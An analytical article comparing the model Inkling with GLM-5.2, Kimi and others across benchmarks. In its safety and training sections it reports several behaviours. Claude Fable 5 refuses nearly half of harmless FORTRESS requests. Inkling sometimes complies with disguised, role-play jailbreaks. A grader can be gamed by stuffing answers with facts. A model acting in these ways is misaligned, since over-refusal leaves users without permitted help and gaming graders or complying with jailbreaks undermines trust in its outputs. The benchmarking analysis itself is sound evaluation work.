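If all ten components counted equally, GLM-5.2 would still lead by about 9.6 points, or by 8.8 to 10.5 given the uncertainty about AA-LCR. Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA would count for less, but hallucination would count for two and a half times as much. Among the nine components with known results, Inkling leads only on factual accuracy, so it would rank first only if that component had a very large weight.

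Total size is not a good explanation either. GLM-5.2 stores 744 billion parameters, fewer than Inkling, and is exactly as large as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which scored about 40. Artificial Analysis listed what changed between the two versions, and the gains convert into index points as follows:

| Test | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 78% | 2.6 |
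| τ³-Bench Banking | 12% | 27% | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 40% | 1.4 |
| CritPt | 5% | 21% | 1.0 |
| SciCode | 43% | 50% | 0.6 |
| AA-LCR | 62% | 71% | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 86% | 89% | 0.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, both components | | | 0.1 |

These add up to about 8.5 of the eleven points. The remaining 2.5 must come from GDPval-AA, which would put GLM-5.1's rating near 1270.

GLM-5.1 scored about the same as Inkling on several of these tests. They tied on CritPt, were within two points of each other on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, and probably had similar ratings for office work. Z AI's update, GLM-5.2, scored eleven points higher on the index than GLM-5.1 without adding parameters, though it also writes far more tokens per task. Inkling's ten-point gap to GLM-5.2 is about the size of that gain, and most of it is in the kinds of work where the update helped.

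Leaked test questions could have inflated some of GLM-5.2's results. The CritPt result is evidence against this as a general explanation, because CritPt's problems are unpublished and GLM-5.2 gained 16 percentage points on it, the same as on Terminal-Bench. This evidence is only indirect, since a model that does well on physics problems may still have seen a particular terminal task before.

### How the model that knows more scores lower

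On AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, Inkling answers 40% of the questions correctly and GLM-5.2 only 25%, yet GLM-5.2 gets slightly more index points, 4.9 against 4.7. GLM-5.2 also has the higher net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at +4 against Inkling's +2.

Converting the hallucination rates into shares of all questions makes the two models comparable. Out of every 100 questions, Inkling failed to answer 60 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 38 of those (63%) and declined almost all of the other 22. GLM-5.2 failed to answer 75 correctly and gave wrong answers to 21 of those (28.1%). The table gives the same conversion for Kimi K2.6 and its successor, Kimi K3, using the rates in Artificial Analysis' July article on Kimi K3.

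| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Published net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 40 | 38 | 22 | +2 | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 21 | 54 | +4 | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 | +6 | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 | +18 | 63% |

The last column shows that when Inkling and GLM-5.2 answer, both are right slightly more than half the time. But Inkling answers about 32 more questions per 100 than GLM-5.2 does. About 15 of those extra answers are right and 17 are wrong, which lowers its net score by about two points.

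That difference is too small to rank the models. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in net scores is about 1.4 points even if the two models' results are unrelated. Chance can't explain the 15-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

The index uses a different formula from the net score, and it penalizes guessing in a less obvious way. If a is the share of questions a model gets right and w the share it gets wrong, the test contributes

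points = 8a + 4 × (1 − w / (1 − a))

Answering more questions does not always raise the total, even though accuracy has twice the weight of non-hallucination. Each right answer shrinks 1 − a, the share of questions not answered correctly, so wrong answers make up a larger part of that share. This effect grows as a model gets more questions right. For GLM-5.2, one more answer raises the total if it has more than about a 45% chance of being right. For Inkling, the threshold is about 64%. Inkling would therefore score higher if it declined questions it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of getting right.

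Kimi K3 shows the same effect. Its hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6, which Artificial Analysis described as a regression. But Kimi K3 gave only one or two more wrong answers per 100 questions than Kimi K2.6. The rate rose mainly because Kimi K3 got 13 more questions right per 100, and the rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly. A high hallucination rate therefore does not always mean many wrong answers, though Inkling does have by far the most wrong answers of the four models in the table.

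GLM-5.2's low accuracy is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis attributes Inkling-Small's 31% accuracy to its size, noting that smaller models typically know fewer facts. But GLM-5.2 has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small and gets only 25% of the questions right. This is probably partly because it declines more than half the questions, and a model gets no credit for answers it knows but doesn't give. The difference in knowledge between GLM-5.2 and Inkling may therefore be smaller than the 15-point gap in accuracy.

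By these figures, Inkling does better than GLM-5.2 only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.9 times the benefit of a right one. Inkling's 15 extra right answers may be worth having for someone who is drafting quiz questions and will check each one. GLM-5.2's caution looks better in legal or medical work, where a confident error can do a great deal of harm.

Inkling's higher hallucination rate has little effect on the overall ranking. If Inkling had kept its 40% accuracy and matched GLM-5.2's hallucination rate of 28.1%, it would have gained 1.4 points on the index and still been more than eight behind.

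### Why Inkling also trails Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6 scored 43, two points more than Inkling, although Inkling narrowly beat it on both of the agentic tests that Artificial Analysis highlighted. Inkling's 48-point Elo lead on GDPval-AA implies that it would win about 57% of comparisons between the two, and is worth half an index point.

Several of Kimi's results come from *Kimi K2.6*, a page by Doubleword, which used to host the model. The page repeats figures from Artificial Analysis and labels them with a later version of the index, although some of the tests it lists belong to older versions. Its figures for AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam match those Artificial Analysis published, so the others are probably accurate too.

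| Component | Inkling | Kimi K2.6 | Inkling's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 40% | 33% | 0.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 | 1190 | 0.5 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 23.7% | 21% | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 87% | 91% | −0.2 |
| SciCode | 46% | 53% | −0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.7% | 36% | −0.8 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 37% | 61% | −1.0 |

Inkling gains 1.4 points on the first three rows and loses 2.5 on the other four, so it is 1.1 points behind Kimi K2.6 on these tests. The rest of the two-point gap must come from Terminal-Bench, AA-LCR and CritPt. Kimi K2.6 scored 70% on AA-LCR, close to the most likely value for Inkling. If Kimi scored between 4% and 12% on CritPt, its total of 43 implies a Terminal-Bench score between 54% and 63%. That range starts just below Inkling's 55%, and the 53.6% that Vals AI measured is at its edge. Kimi K2.6 was probably a little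 better than Inkling at terminal work, but this is the least certain part of the comparison.

The two-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and Inkling is also only about 1.2 to 1.7 times its standard error, by the estimate used earlier for Inkling's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra, so their order could easily change on a new set of tasks. Despite their similar totals, Kimi K2.6 was better at hard academic questions and scientific code, while Inkling did better on factual knowledge and slightly better on office work.

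Kimi K2.6's largest single advantage over Inkling is its lower hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported that the rate had fallen to 39% from 65% in Kimi K2.5, and took this as a sign that the newer model was better at abstaining when uncertain. Inkling's rate of 63% is very close to that of Kimi K2.5, one of the models whose responses Thinking Machines Lab used to start Inkling's post-training. Inkling may have picked up its tendency to hallucinate from those responses, since a model that learns to imitate another's confident answers may learn to answer confidently even when it lacks the facts. The similarity could just as well be a coincidence, because most of the post-training came afterwards. Moonshot AI's progress between the two Kimi versions suggests that the tendency can be corrected. With Kimi K2.6's hallucination rate and its own accuracy, Inkling would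 have scored about 42.

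## Benchmark results reported by Thinking Machines

Inkling compares with three other models in Thinking Machines Lab's own benchmarks much as it does on the index. The lab gives text-based results for Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.2 on 15 tests. Inkling beats Nemotron on 14 of them and GLM-5.2 on two. It is roughly level with Kimi K2.6 in the lab's benchmarks. Five of the 15 results come from Artificial Analysis, though, so they aren't independent support for the index.

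The table shows the other ten, together with BrowseComp, for which the lab had no figure for Nemotron or GLM-5.2. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0 | 37.4 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 48.2 | 51.4 | 64.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
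| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6 | 70.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 95.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.3 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 | 71.3 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 84.6 |
| MCP Atlas | 76.0 | 44.7 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 83.3 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 45.5 | 34.3 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 55.9 | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| BrowseComp | 77.1 | – | – | 83.2 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 88.0 |
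| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9 | 32.4 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 57.0 | 77.3 | 68.3 |
| IFBench | 79.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 63.5 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | 88.7 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 |

Leaving out BrowseComp, Inkling's wins come to the following:

| Rival | Inkling's wins, all 15 tests | Inkling's wins, the ten not from Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 14 | 9 |
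| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 |

A count like this ignores the size of each win. Inkling's 0.3-point lead over Kimi K2.6 on Global-MMLU-Lite counts as much as its 12.5-point deficit on Toolathlon. The comparison with Nemotron 3 Ultra is still informative, because Inkling's three-point lead over it on the index could have been luck. If the two models were equally good and the ten tests were independent, Inkling would win nine or more only about 1% of the time. The tests aren't independent (three of them are coding tests), and the lab chose which ones to publish. Even so, these results make Inkling's lead over Nemotron look less likely to be luck.

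The lab copied its scores for five tests from Artificial Analysis: Humanity's Last Exam without tools, GPQA Diamond, GDPval-AA v2, the banking test and AA-Omniscience. These tests carry 64% of the weight in version 4.1 of the index, and the lab's table matches the index on them because both use the same measurements. An advantage of copying the scores is that one firm tested every model in the same way. Z AI's card for its model, *GLM-5.2-FP8* (2026), gives GLM-5.2 91.2% on GPQA Diamond, while the Artificial Analysis figure in the lab's table is 89.5%. Using Z AI's number would have made Inkling look slightly worse by comparison.

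Vals AI, which tested Inkling on the day of its release, provides a better outside check. It gave Inkling 34.1% on its own index, which includes coding and corporate-finance tests. Inkling ranked 30th of 43 models overall and ninth among open-weight models. That is a few places lower than on the Artificial Analysis index, although the two firms test different sets of models.

### How the lab ran the tests

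Thinking Machines Lab ran all its tests of Inkling at a reasoning effort of 0.99 and a temperature of 1.0. Hugging Face lists 0.7 as "medium" effort, so 0.99 must be near the top of the scale, and Inkling would probably score lower at lower effort settings.

On coding tests, Thinking Machines stopped each attempt at 256,000 tokens, while Z AI allowed GLM-5.2 a context of 400,000 tokens on SWE-bench Pro. Neither company has published a run with the other's limit, and it is hard to estimate how many more tasks GLM-5.2 solved because of its larger limit.

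Thinking Machines took most of the other models' coding scores from their developers. For SWE-bench Verified, it ran Inkling in a harness that offers only a command line and used the developers' scores for the other models. For Terminal-Bench, it ran Inkling in an internal coding harness, used the developers' scores for other models where available, and tested the rest in its internal harness.

Raschka regards the results as a snapshot from the time of release and warns that small gaps across such setups are hard to interpret. The published AIME 2026 scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro support this warning. Thinking Machines Lab reports 96.7% and Z AI reports 94.6%, a difference of 2.1 points, while Inkling's lead over the model is 0.4 points.

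The lab also scored a Terminal-Bench attempt as zero if Inkling had found the solution by searching the web. It says there were few such cases. This was the right decision, because copying a published solution shows little about a model's ability to write one. These cases show that the lab's harness gave Inkling access to the web, and the lab does not say whether the rivals' makers applied the same penalty.

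Thinking Machines has revised its table since release. An early version had comparison scores from July 14 and no Toolathlon results. Inkling's score has since changed from 74.1% to 76.0% on MCP Atlas, its office-work rating from 1233 to 1238, and its net score on AA-Omniscience from 1.0 to 2.1. None of the changes turns a win into a loss. Without Toolathlon, Inkling would have beaten Nemotron 3 Ultra on 13 of 14 tests and GLM-5.2 on the same two.

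### Reasoning and mathematics

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Inkling scored 97.1% on the 2026 problems, so on average it missed slightly less than one of the 30. Nemotron 3 Ultra missed fewer than two on average, and GLM-5.2 missed about one problem for every four times it took the test.

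Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the models. The full range, from Nemotron to Claude Fable 5, is 5.7 percentage points, or less than two problems, and one awkward problem could account for much of it. The same two models are 27 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

Artificial Analysis removed AIME 2025 from its index in January 2026 for this reason. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had both reached nearly 97% on it. Besides real skill, it suggests that the problems may have been in the training data, or that developers may have tuned their models to the test, knowingly or not. The 2026 contest took place months before Inkling's release, so the same doubts apply to Inkling and its rivals. AIME can still show that a model isn't bad at mathematics.

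The version of Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which lets a model look things up or run calculations before it answers, separates the models better. Tools raised Inkling's score by 16 points, from 29.7% to 46.0%, and GLM-5.2's by about 15, so the gap between them narrowed only from 10.4 points to 8.7. Kimi K2.6 gained 18 points and stayed well ahead of Inkling. The with-tools figures come from different companies and may not all cover the same questions. Z AI's card lists the same 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and marks it as covering the full exam, including image questions, while GLM-5.2's 54.7% covers only the text questions.

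### Coding and the effect of the harness

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of what is wrong, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Inkling solved 388 of them (77.6%), while GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved between 400 and 403. With 500 problems, the standard error of each score is just under two percentage points, so a lead of 12 to 15 problems is weak evidence that those models are better at this task. Vals AI measured 75.5% for Inkling on a subset of the same problems, which suggests that Thinking Machines' figure is about right.

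Inkling's deficits vary more on SWE-bench Pro, where the changes are larger and usually involve several files. It is about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, four points behind Kimi K2.6 and eight behind GLM-5.2. The public part of the test has 731 problems, which makes GLM-5.2's lead about three times its standard error. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, solved 80%, and its lead over GLM-5.2 is much larger than GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling.

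Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only test in the lab's table that is also in the index but that the lab didn't copy from Artificial Analysis. The published scores for Inkling and GLM-5.2 differ according to who ran the test and how:

| Who ran the test | Harness | Inkling | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's maker, as listed by Thinking Machines Lab | The lab's internal harness for Inkling, Claude Code for GLM-5.2 | 63.8% | 82.7% |
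| Z AI | Terminus 2 | – | 81.0% |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminus 2 | 55% | 78% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 47.6% | – |

Inkling scores almost nine points higher in the lab's harness than in the one Artificial Analysis uses, a difference of about eight tasks out of 89. GLM-5.2 scores almost five points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than in Artificial Analysis's test. GLM-5.2 leads Inkling by 19 points in the lab's table and by 23 in Artificial Analysis's results. If the index had used the lab's figures for both models, Inkling would have gained about 1.4 index points and GLM-5.2 about 0.7, narrowing the gap between them on the index from ten points to a little over nine.

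A harness controls the model's tools, limits and instructions, and how much of the terminal's output the model receives at each step, so it can easily make this much difference. Epoch AI therefore lists Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software.

Switching from Terminus 2 to another harness can raise or lower a score. Z AI's card gives two scores for several models, one with Terminus 2 and the best that Z AI found reported with another harness. GLM-5.1's score rose from 63.5% to 69%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85% to 78.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 74% to 70.7%. A fixed correction therefore would not make different companies' Terminal-Bench scores comparable.

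The harness doesn't explain all of the variation either, because Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both used Terminus 2 and their scores for Inkling still differ by more than seven points. Running the same 89 tasks three times leaves an error of at most three points in each firm's score, or about four points in the difference between them, so chance alone is somewhat unlikely to explain the gap. Time limits, the company serving the model and early software faults could all have contributed.

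Testers set different limits on each attempt. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm normally stops an attempt after two hours or 250 rounds of planning and action. The firm says these limits mostly affect models stuck in a loop and make no consistent difference to the scores. Z AI allowed GLM-5.2 four hours and 500 rounds, and its Terminus 2 result is three points higher than Artificial Analysis' result.

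The size of the swing in Inkling's score is a little surprising, because Thinking Machines Lab trained the model in a variety of harnesses and randomly varied the available tools so that it would depend less on any one setup. It may still work better in the lab's own software. For a developer who plans to use different software, the 55% from Artificial Analysis is probably the better guide.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's 64.0% is the closest score in the row to Inkling's 63.8%, but the two models may not have been run in the same harness. Z AI's card also lists 64 for DeepSeek under Terminus 2, the harness in which Inkling reached only 55%. If Thinking Machines took its DeepSeek figure from such a run, DeepSeek is about nine points ahead when both models use the same harness.

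### Tool use and web search

MCP Atlas tests whether a model can find and combine the right tools for a request. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside software. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, wrote the 1,000 tasks, which draw on 220 tools. One task asks for the IPO prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google, and what percentage lower the lowest was than the highest. For each task, the model sees 10 to 25 tools, including several plausible ones it doesn't need. Each task's correct answer comes split into separate claims, and an AI judge scores the model's response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each claim. The model passes if its average is at least 0.75.

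In Scale AI's own ranking, Inkling scores 76.0% (±2.6 points) and GLM-5.2 scores 77.8% (±2.6 points). These scores are too close to show which model is better, which makes this one of Inkling's best agentic results. In Thinking Machines' table, Inkling is eight points ahead of Kimi K2.6.

Thinking Machines Lab's figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra on this test, 44.7%, is probably too low or at least out of date. Scale AI reports 63.1% for Nemotron in its "thinking" mode. The lab's figure may come from a run without that mode, but the lab has not explained it. Using Scale AI's score reduces Inkling's lead from 31 points, the largest gap in the comparison with Nemotron, to a fairly ordinary 13. Inkling's win count stays at 14.

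Toolathlon, short for "tool decathlon", has longer tasks spread over many everyday programs, such as calendars, online shops and databases. Inkling does much worse here, scoring 45.5%, which is ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra but more than ten points behind all three leading Chinese models in the table. The order of the Chinese models can also change with the edition of the test. On Toolathlon Verified, the edition in the lab's table, GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by four points. On Z AI's card, which lists the test as Tool-Decathlon, DeepSeek leads by almost five. Both differences are smaller than Inkling's deficits in the lab's table.

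BrowseComp questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find on the web. The lab let the harness manage the context, which usually means trimming or summarizing earlier steps so that a long search fits in the model's memory. Inkling scored 77.1%, six points below both Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The three tests suggest that Inkling handles short sequences of tool calls about as well as the best open-weight models but falls behind them on longer ones. Its results on the index's office tasks fit that pattern, though three tests are limited evidence for it.

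### Facts and instructions

SimpleQA Verified is a set of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. Inkling scored 43.9%, almost six points above GLM-5.2, in line with Inkling's higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience. It trails DeepSeek V4 Pro (57.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.3%). Inkling is therefore ahead of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 in factual knowledge, but not ahead of every Chinese open-weight model.

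The lab worked hard to keep Inkling from inventing facts. During reinforcement learning, one AI grader checked each response against a list of points a good answer should contain. A model can cheat such a grader by adding every fact that might be on the list, so a second grader searched the web to verify the claims and penalized false ones. The lab also trained Inkling on short questions where an answer earned a reward only if it was likely enough to be right, so the best policy was to say "I don't know" when in doubt.

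Given this training, Inkling's 63% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is disappointing. The training may not have carried over to the specialist fields in that test. The lab also taught Inkling to give a best guess when users ask for one, and the model may guess too readily when they haven't asked. Without results from before the training, it is impossible to tell whether the training failed or kept the rate from being even higher.

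IFBench, Inkling's other win over GLM-5.2, has 294 prompts with unusual rules about the form of the answer, which a program can check. Inkling scored 79.8% and GLM-5.2 73.3%. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from the index a month before Inkling came out. At a weight of 5%, it would have narrowed the ten-point gap by a third of a point. IFBench scores are a poor guide to how capable these models are in general, since Claude Fable 5, which led the index when the lab published its table, has the lowest score in the row, at 63.5%, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has the highest.

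### Images, audio, languages and forecasts

The lab also tested several abilities that earn no direct credit on the index, such as understanding images, speech and languages other than English.

The models score similarly on Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in many languages. Inkling's 88.7% is within a point of GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three points above Nemotron 3 Ultra.

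Image input matters more, because Thinking Machines lists no vision scores for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Nemotron 3 Ultra. The two Kimi models are the only open-weight models in the main table with vision scores.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro | 73.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| CharXiv | 78.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| CharXiv, with Python | 82.0% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 89.4% |

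MMMU Pro has 1,730 questions from many academic subjects, each with ten possible answers and a picture or diagram that the model must read. Its scores come from Artificial Analysis. CharXiv asks for conclusions from charts in scientific papers, and in the version with Python the model can write code to crop or enlarge the image. The lab enlarged smaller images, up to twice their original length, before giving them to Inkling, which may help with fine print. Kimi K2.6 beats Inkling on all three tests, so it would have been a better choice for someone who needs an open-weight model only for pictures.

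Kimi K2.6 has no scores on the audio benchmarks. For audio, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with two open-weight models built for several kinds of input, Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, and with two closed models.

| Model | Audio MC | MMAU | VoiceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 56.6% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.3% | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 23.2% | 76.7% | 89.4% |
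| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (closed) | 37.6% | 81.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 66.8% | 82.5% | 94.3% |

Audio MC tests spoken conversations over several turns, MMAU covers speech, music and other sounds, and VoiceBench tests spoken requests to an assistant. Inkling scores more than twice as high as either open-weight rival on Audio MC, and all three models score within three points of one another on the other two tests. Inkling is far larger than both rivals, which probably explains its lead on Audio MC, where a model has to remember and reason as well as process audio. The rivals perform just as well on MMAU and are much cheaper to run.

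The large Audio MC result deserves some caution because the lab tested rival models itself when the official ranking had no scores for them. On VoiceBench, which grades answers by matching text, the lab added an instruction to use the expected format. That seems fair, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those published elsewhere. Hugging Face tried six recordings at two or three effort levels each, and Inkling failed only once, on a logic question at the lowest effort. The trial is tiny, but its results are consistent with the lab's finding that the model can follow speech.

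Inkling comes closest to the best closed models in forecasting. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a model gives an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. On the Prophet Arena test, Inkling scored 0.1617, slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 (0.1605), GPT-5.5 (0.1598) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.1594), and better than Kimi K2.6 (0.1675).

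On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, Inkling tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.1 without web search, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.1 and Kimi K2.6 at 58.1. The lab had rewarded Inkling for accurate probabilities on a large collection of real questions with known outcomes, and the training seems to have worked. These results come from a different version of Inkling than the one the lab released, and there are none for GLM-5.2 or Nemotron 3 Ultra.

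### Refusing harmful requests

FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, for example about weapons, while still answering harmless ones that look similar. It scores each separately, and higher is better for both. The two scores need to be read together because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous requests and fail the harmless ones.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests |
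|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Thinking Machines Lab describes Inkling's safeguards as the strongest of any open-weight model it compared on FORTRESS. Inkling's advantage over Nemotron 3 Ultra is mainly on harmless requests, where it scores five points higher. On harmful requests it leads by only 0.4 points, a negligible difference. It beats GLM-5.2 by about six points on each type of request. Claude Fable 5 blocks far more harmful requests, but its score on harmless requests suggests that it also refuses nearly half of those.

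Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which uses plainly harmful requests. Every other model in the lab's comparison scored at least 98%, so the test, like AIME, no longer separates them. Disguised requests are harder, and the lab acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies when a harmful prompt uses role-play or approaches the subject indirectly. The lab advises developers to add separate software that filters the model's inputs and outputs.

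Refusal scores also mean less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone who downloads Inkling can train it to stop refusing. The lab therefore tested versions with the refusals suppressed, to estimate how much Inkling could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of the open-weight models already available. The lab published no scores from those tests, and it was still studying how fine-tuning changes the model's safety.

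## Blind comparisons and long office tasks

People who compared web apps without knowing which model had built them rated Inkling almost as highly as GLM-5.2. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Inkling scored roughly 430 points lower than GLM-5.2. It also scored lower than Nemotron 3 Ultra, the US model it beats on the index. On a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with AI agents, Inkling ranked ninth among open-weight models in July and eleventh in August, ahead of every other US open-weight model.

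### Web apps judged by people

Design Arena is a website where people choose between designs made by different AI models. Its founders wanted to measure taste, usability and aesthetics, according to its profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor. For web apps, according to the research firm Sacra, each model works in a standard sandbox where it can write files, run commands, search the web, use a database and put the app online. People then compare two apps blind, and the site turns their choices into Elo-style ratings.

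Thinking Machines Lab published Design Arena ratings for 18 models when it released Inkling. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 1333, and Inkling tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for seventh place at 1257. GLM-5.2, at 1275, was the only open-weight model ahead of Inkling. Latent Space (2026) reported that Design Arena ranked Inkling ninth, so the lab's chart probably omits a couple of higher-rated models. The chart also omits DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Design Arena called Inkling its highest-ranked US open-weight model, which is also its position on the Intelligence Index.

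The lab's chart has no vote counts or margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. Sacra reports that a model needs around 200 comparisons for a reliable rating. If a model wins about half of its n comparisons, the standard error of its rating is

(400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n

With 200 comparisons, the standard error is about 25 points for one model's score and 35 for the difference between two. GLM-5.2's 18-point lead over Inkling would then be half its standard error. Each model would need about 3,000 comparisons for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Inkling may have had far more than 200 by the time the lab published the chart, but on these figures it's safest to treat the two models as tied.

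The Elo formula converts the rating gaps into expected win rates. The table lists these beside the win rates on GDPval-AA v2, where AI judges compare office work. It uses mid-July ratings where Artificial Analysis updated them.

| Opponent | Inkling's lead on Design Arena | Expected win rate | Inkling's lead on GDPval-AA v2 | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | −72 | 40% | −522 | 5% |
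| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3 | 50% | −510 | 5% |
| GLM-5.2 | −18 | 47% | −276 | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | +8 | 51% | +48 | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +72 | 60% | +229 | 79% |

Apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, the models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are much smaller on Design Arena. Claude Fable 5 is 144 points above Kimi K2.5 there and 751 points above it on GDPval-AA. If GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling shrank in the same proportion, it would be 53 points. The actual lead is 18 points, and the 35-point difference is one standard error at 200 comparisons each. So most of the contrast between 47% and 17% comes from the generally smaller gaps on Design Arena, and the rest could be chance.

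### Why the win rates differ

The kind of task probably matters most. Many models can now build a decent web app from one prompt, so voters choose partly on taste. An office task gives a model more ways to be plainly wrong, such as leaving the drummer out of a stage plot. Everyday chat also brings models close together. Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote, placed Gemini 4 Carbon first on its text leaderboard in November, with a score of 1527 (Arena, 2026). MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored one point more than Inkling on the July index, had 1466. At those scores, the newer Gemini model would win only 59% of comparisons between the two.

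Careless voting also pulls win rates toward 50%, but it can't explain much of the contrast on its own. If careful voters would choose Inkling 17% of the time, about 92% of all votes would have to be random to raise its win rate to 47%.

Human voters can also separate models about as clearly as AI judges do. Arena (2026) had collected 391,241 votes on web development by June 19, a month before Inkling's release. Its ratings of 1593 for GLM-5.2 and 1505 for MiniMax-M3 imply that GLM-5.2 would win 62% of the time. The AI judges' ratings of the same two models' office work imply 65%. But Claude Fable 5's implied win rate against GLM-5.2 is 59% on Arena's web leaderboard and 58% on Design Arena, compared with 80% on GDPval-AA. Two separate groups of voters therefore give the best closed model only a small lead over GLM-5.2 in web development. This suggests that the difference in Claude Fable 5's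 lead comes more from the task than from the judges, although only a test in which people and AI models graded the same files could settle it.

Appearance may help Inkling on Design Arena as well. Someone who tries an app for a minute will notice an ugly layout but may not notice that a form fails to save its data. Design Arena and GDPval-AA don't show how much of a rating comes from appearance, but AA-Briefcase grades appearance separately.

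### Long office projects

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase in June 2026 and at first kept it out of the index. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks across four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. Specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote them. A model might have to find the relevant facts among nearly 2,000 files, then produce a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up. The files include exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of them contradictory. The tasks and files are private, so leaked answers are less of a concern.

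Each submission gets three grades. The first comes from a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, such as using the right evidence and reaching the right conclusion. For the other two, graders compare submissions from two models and choose the one with the better analysis and, separately, the one with the more professional presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three grades into a single Elo rating.

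| Model | AA-Briefcase rating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1583 | July 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 1547 | July 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1495 | July 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 1266 | June 18 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1116 | June 18 |
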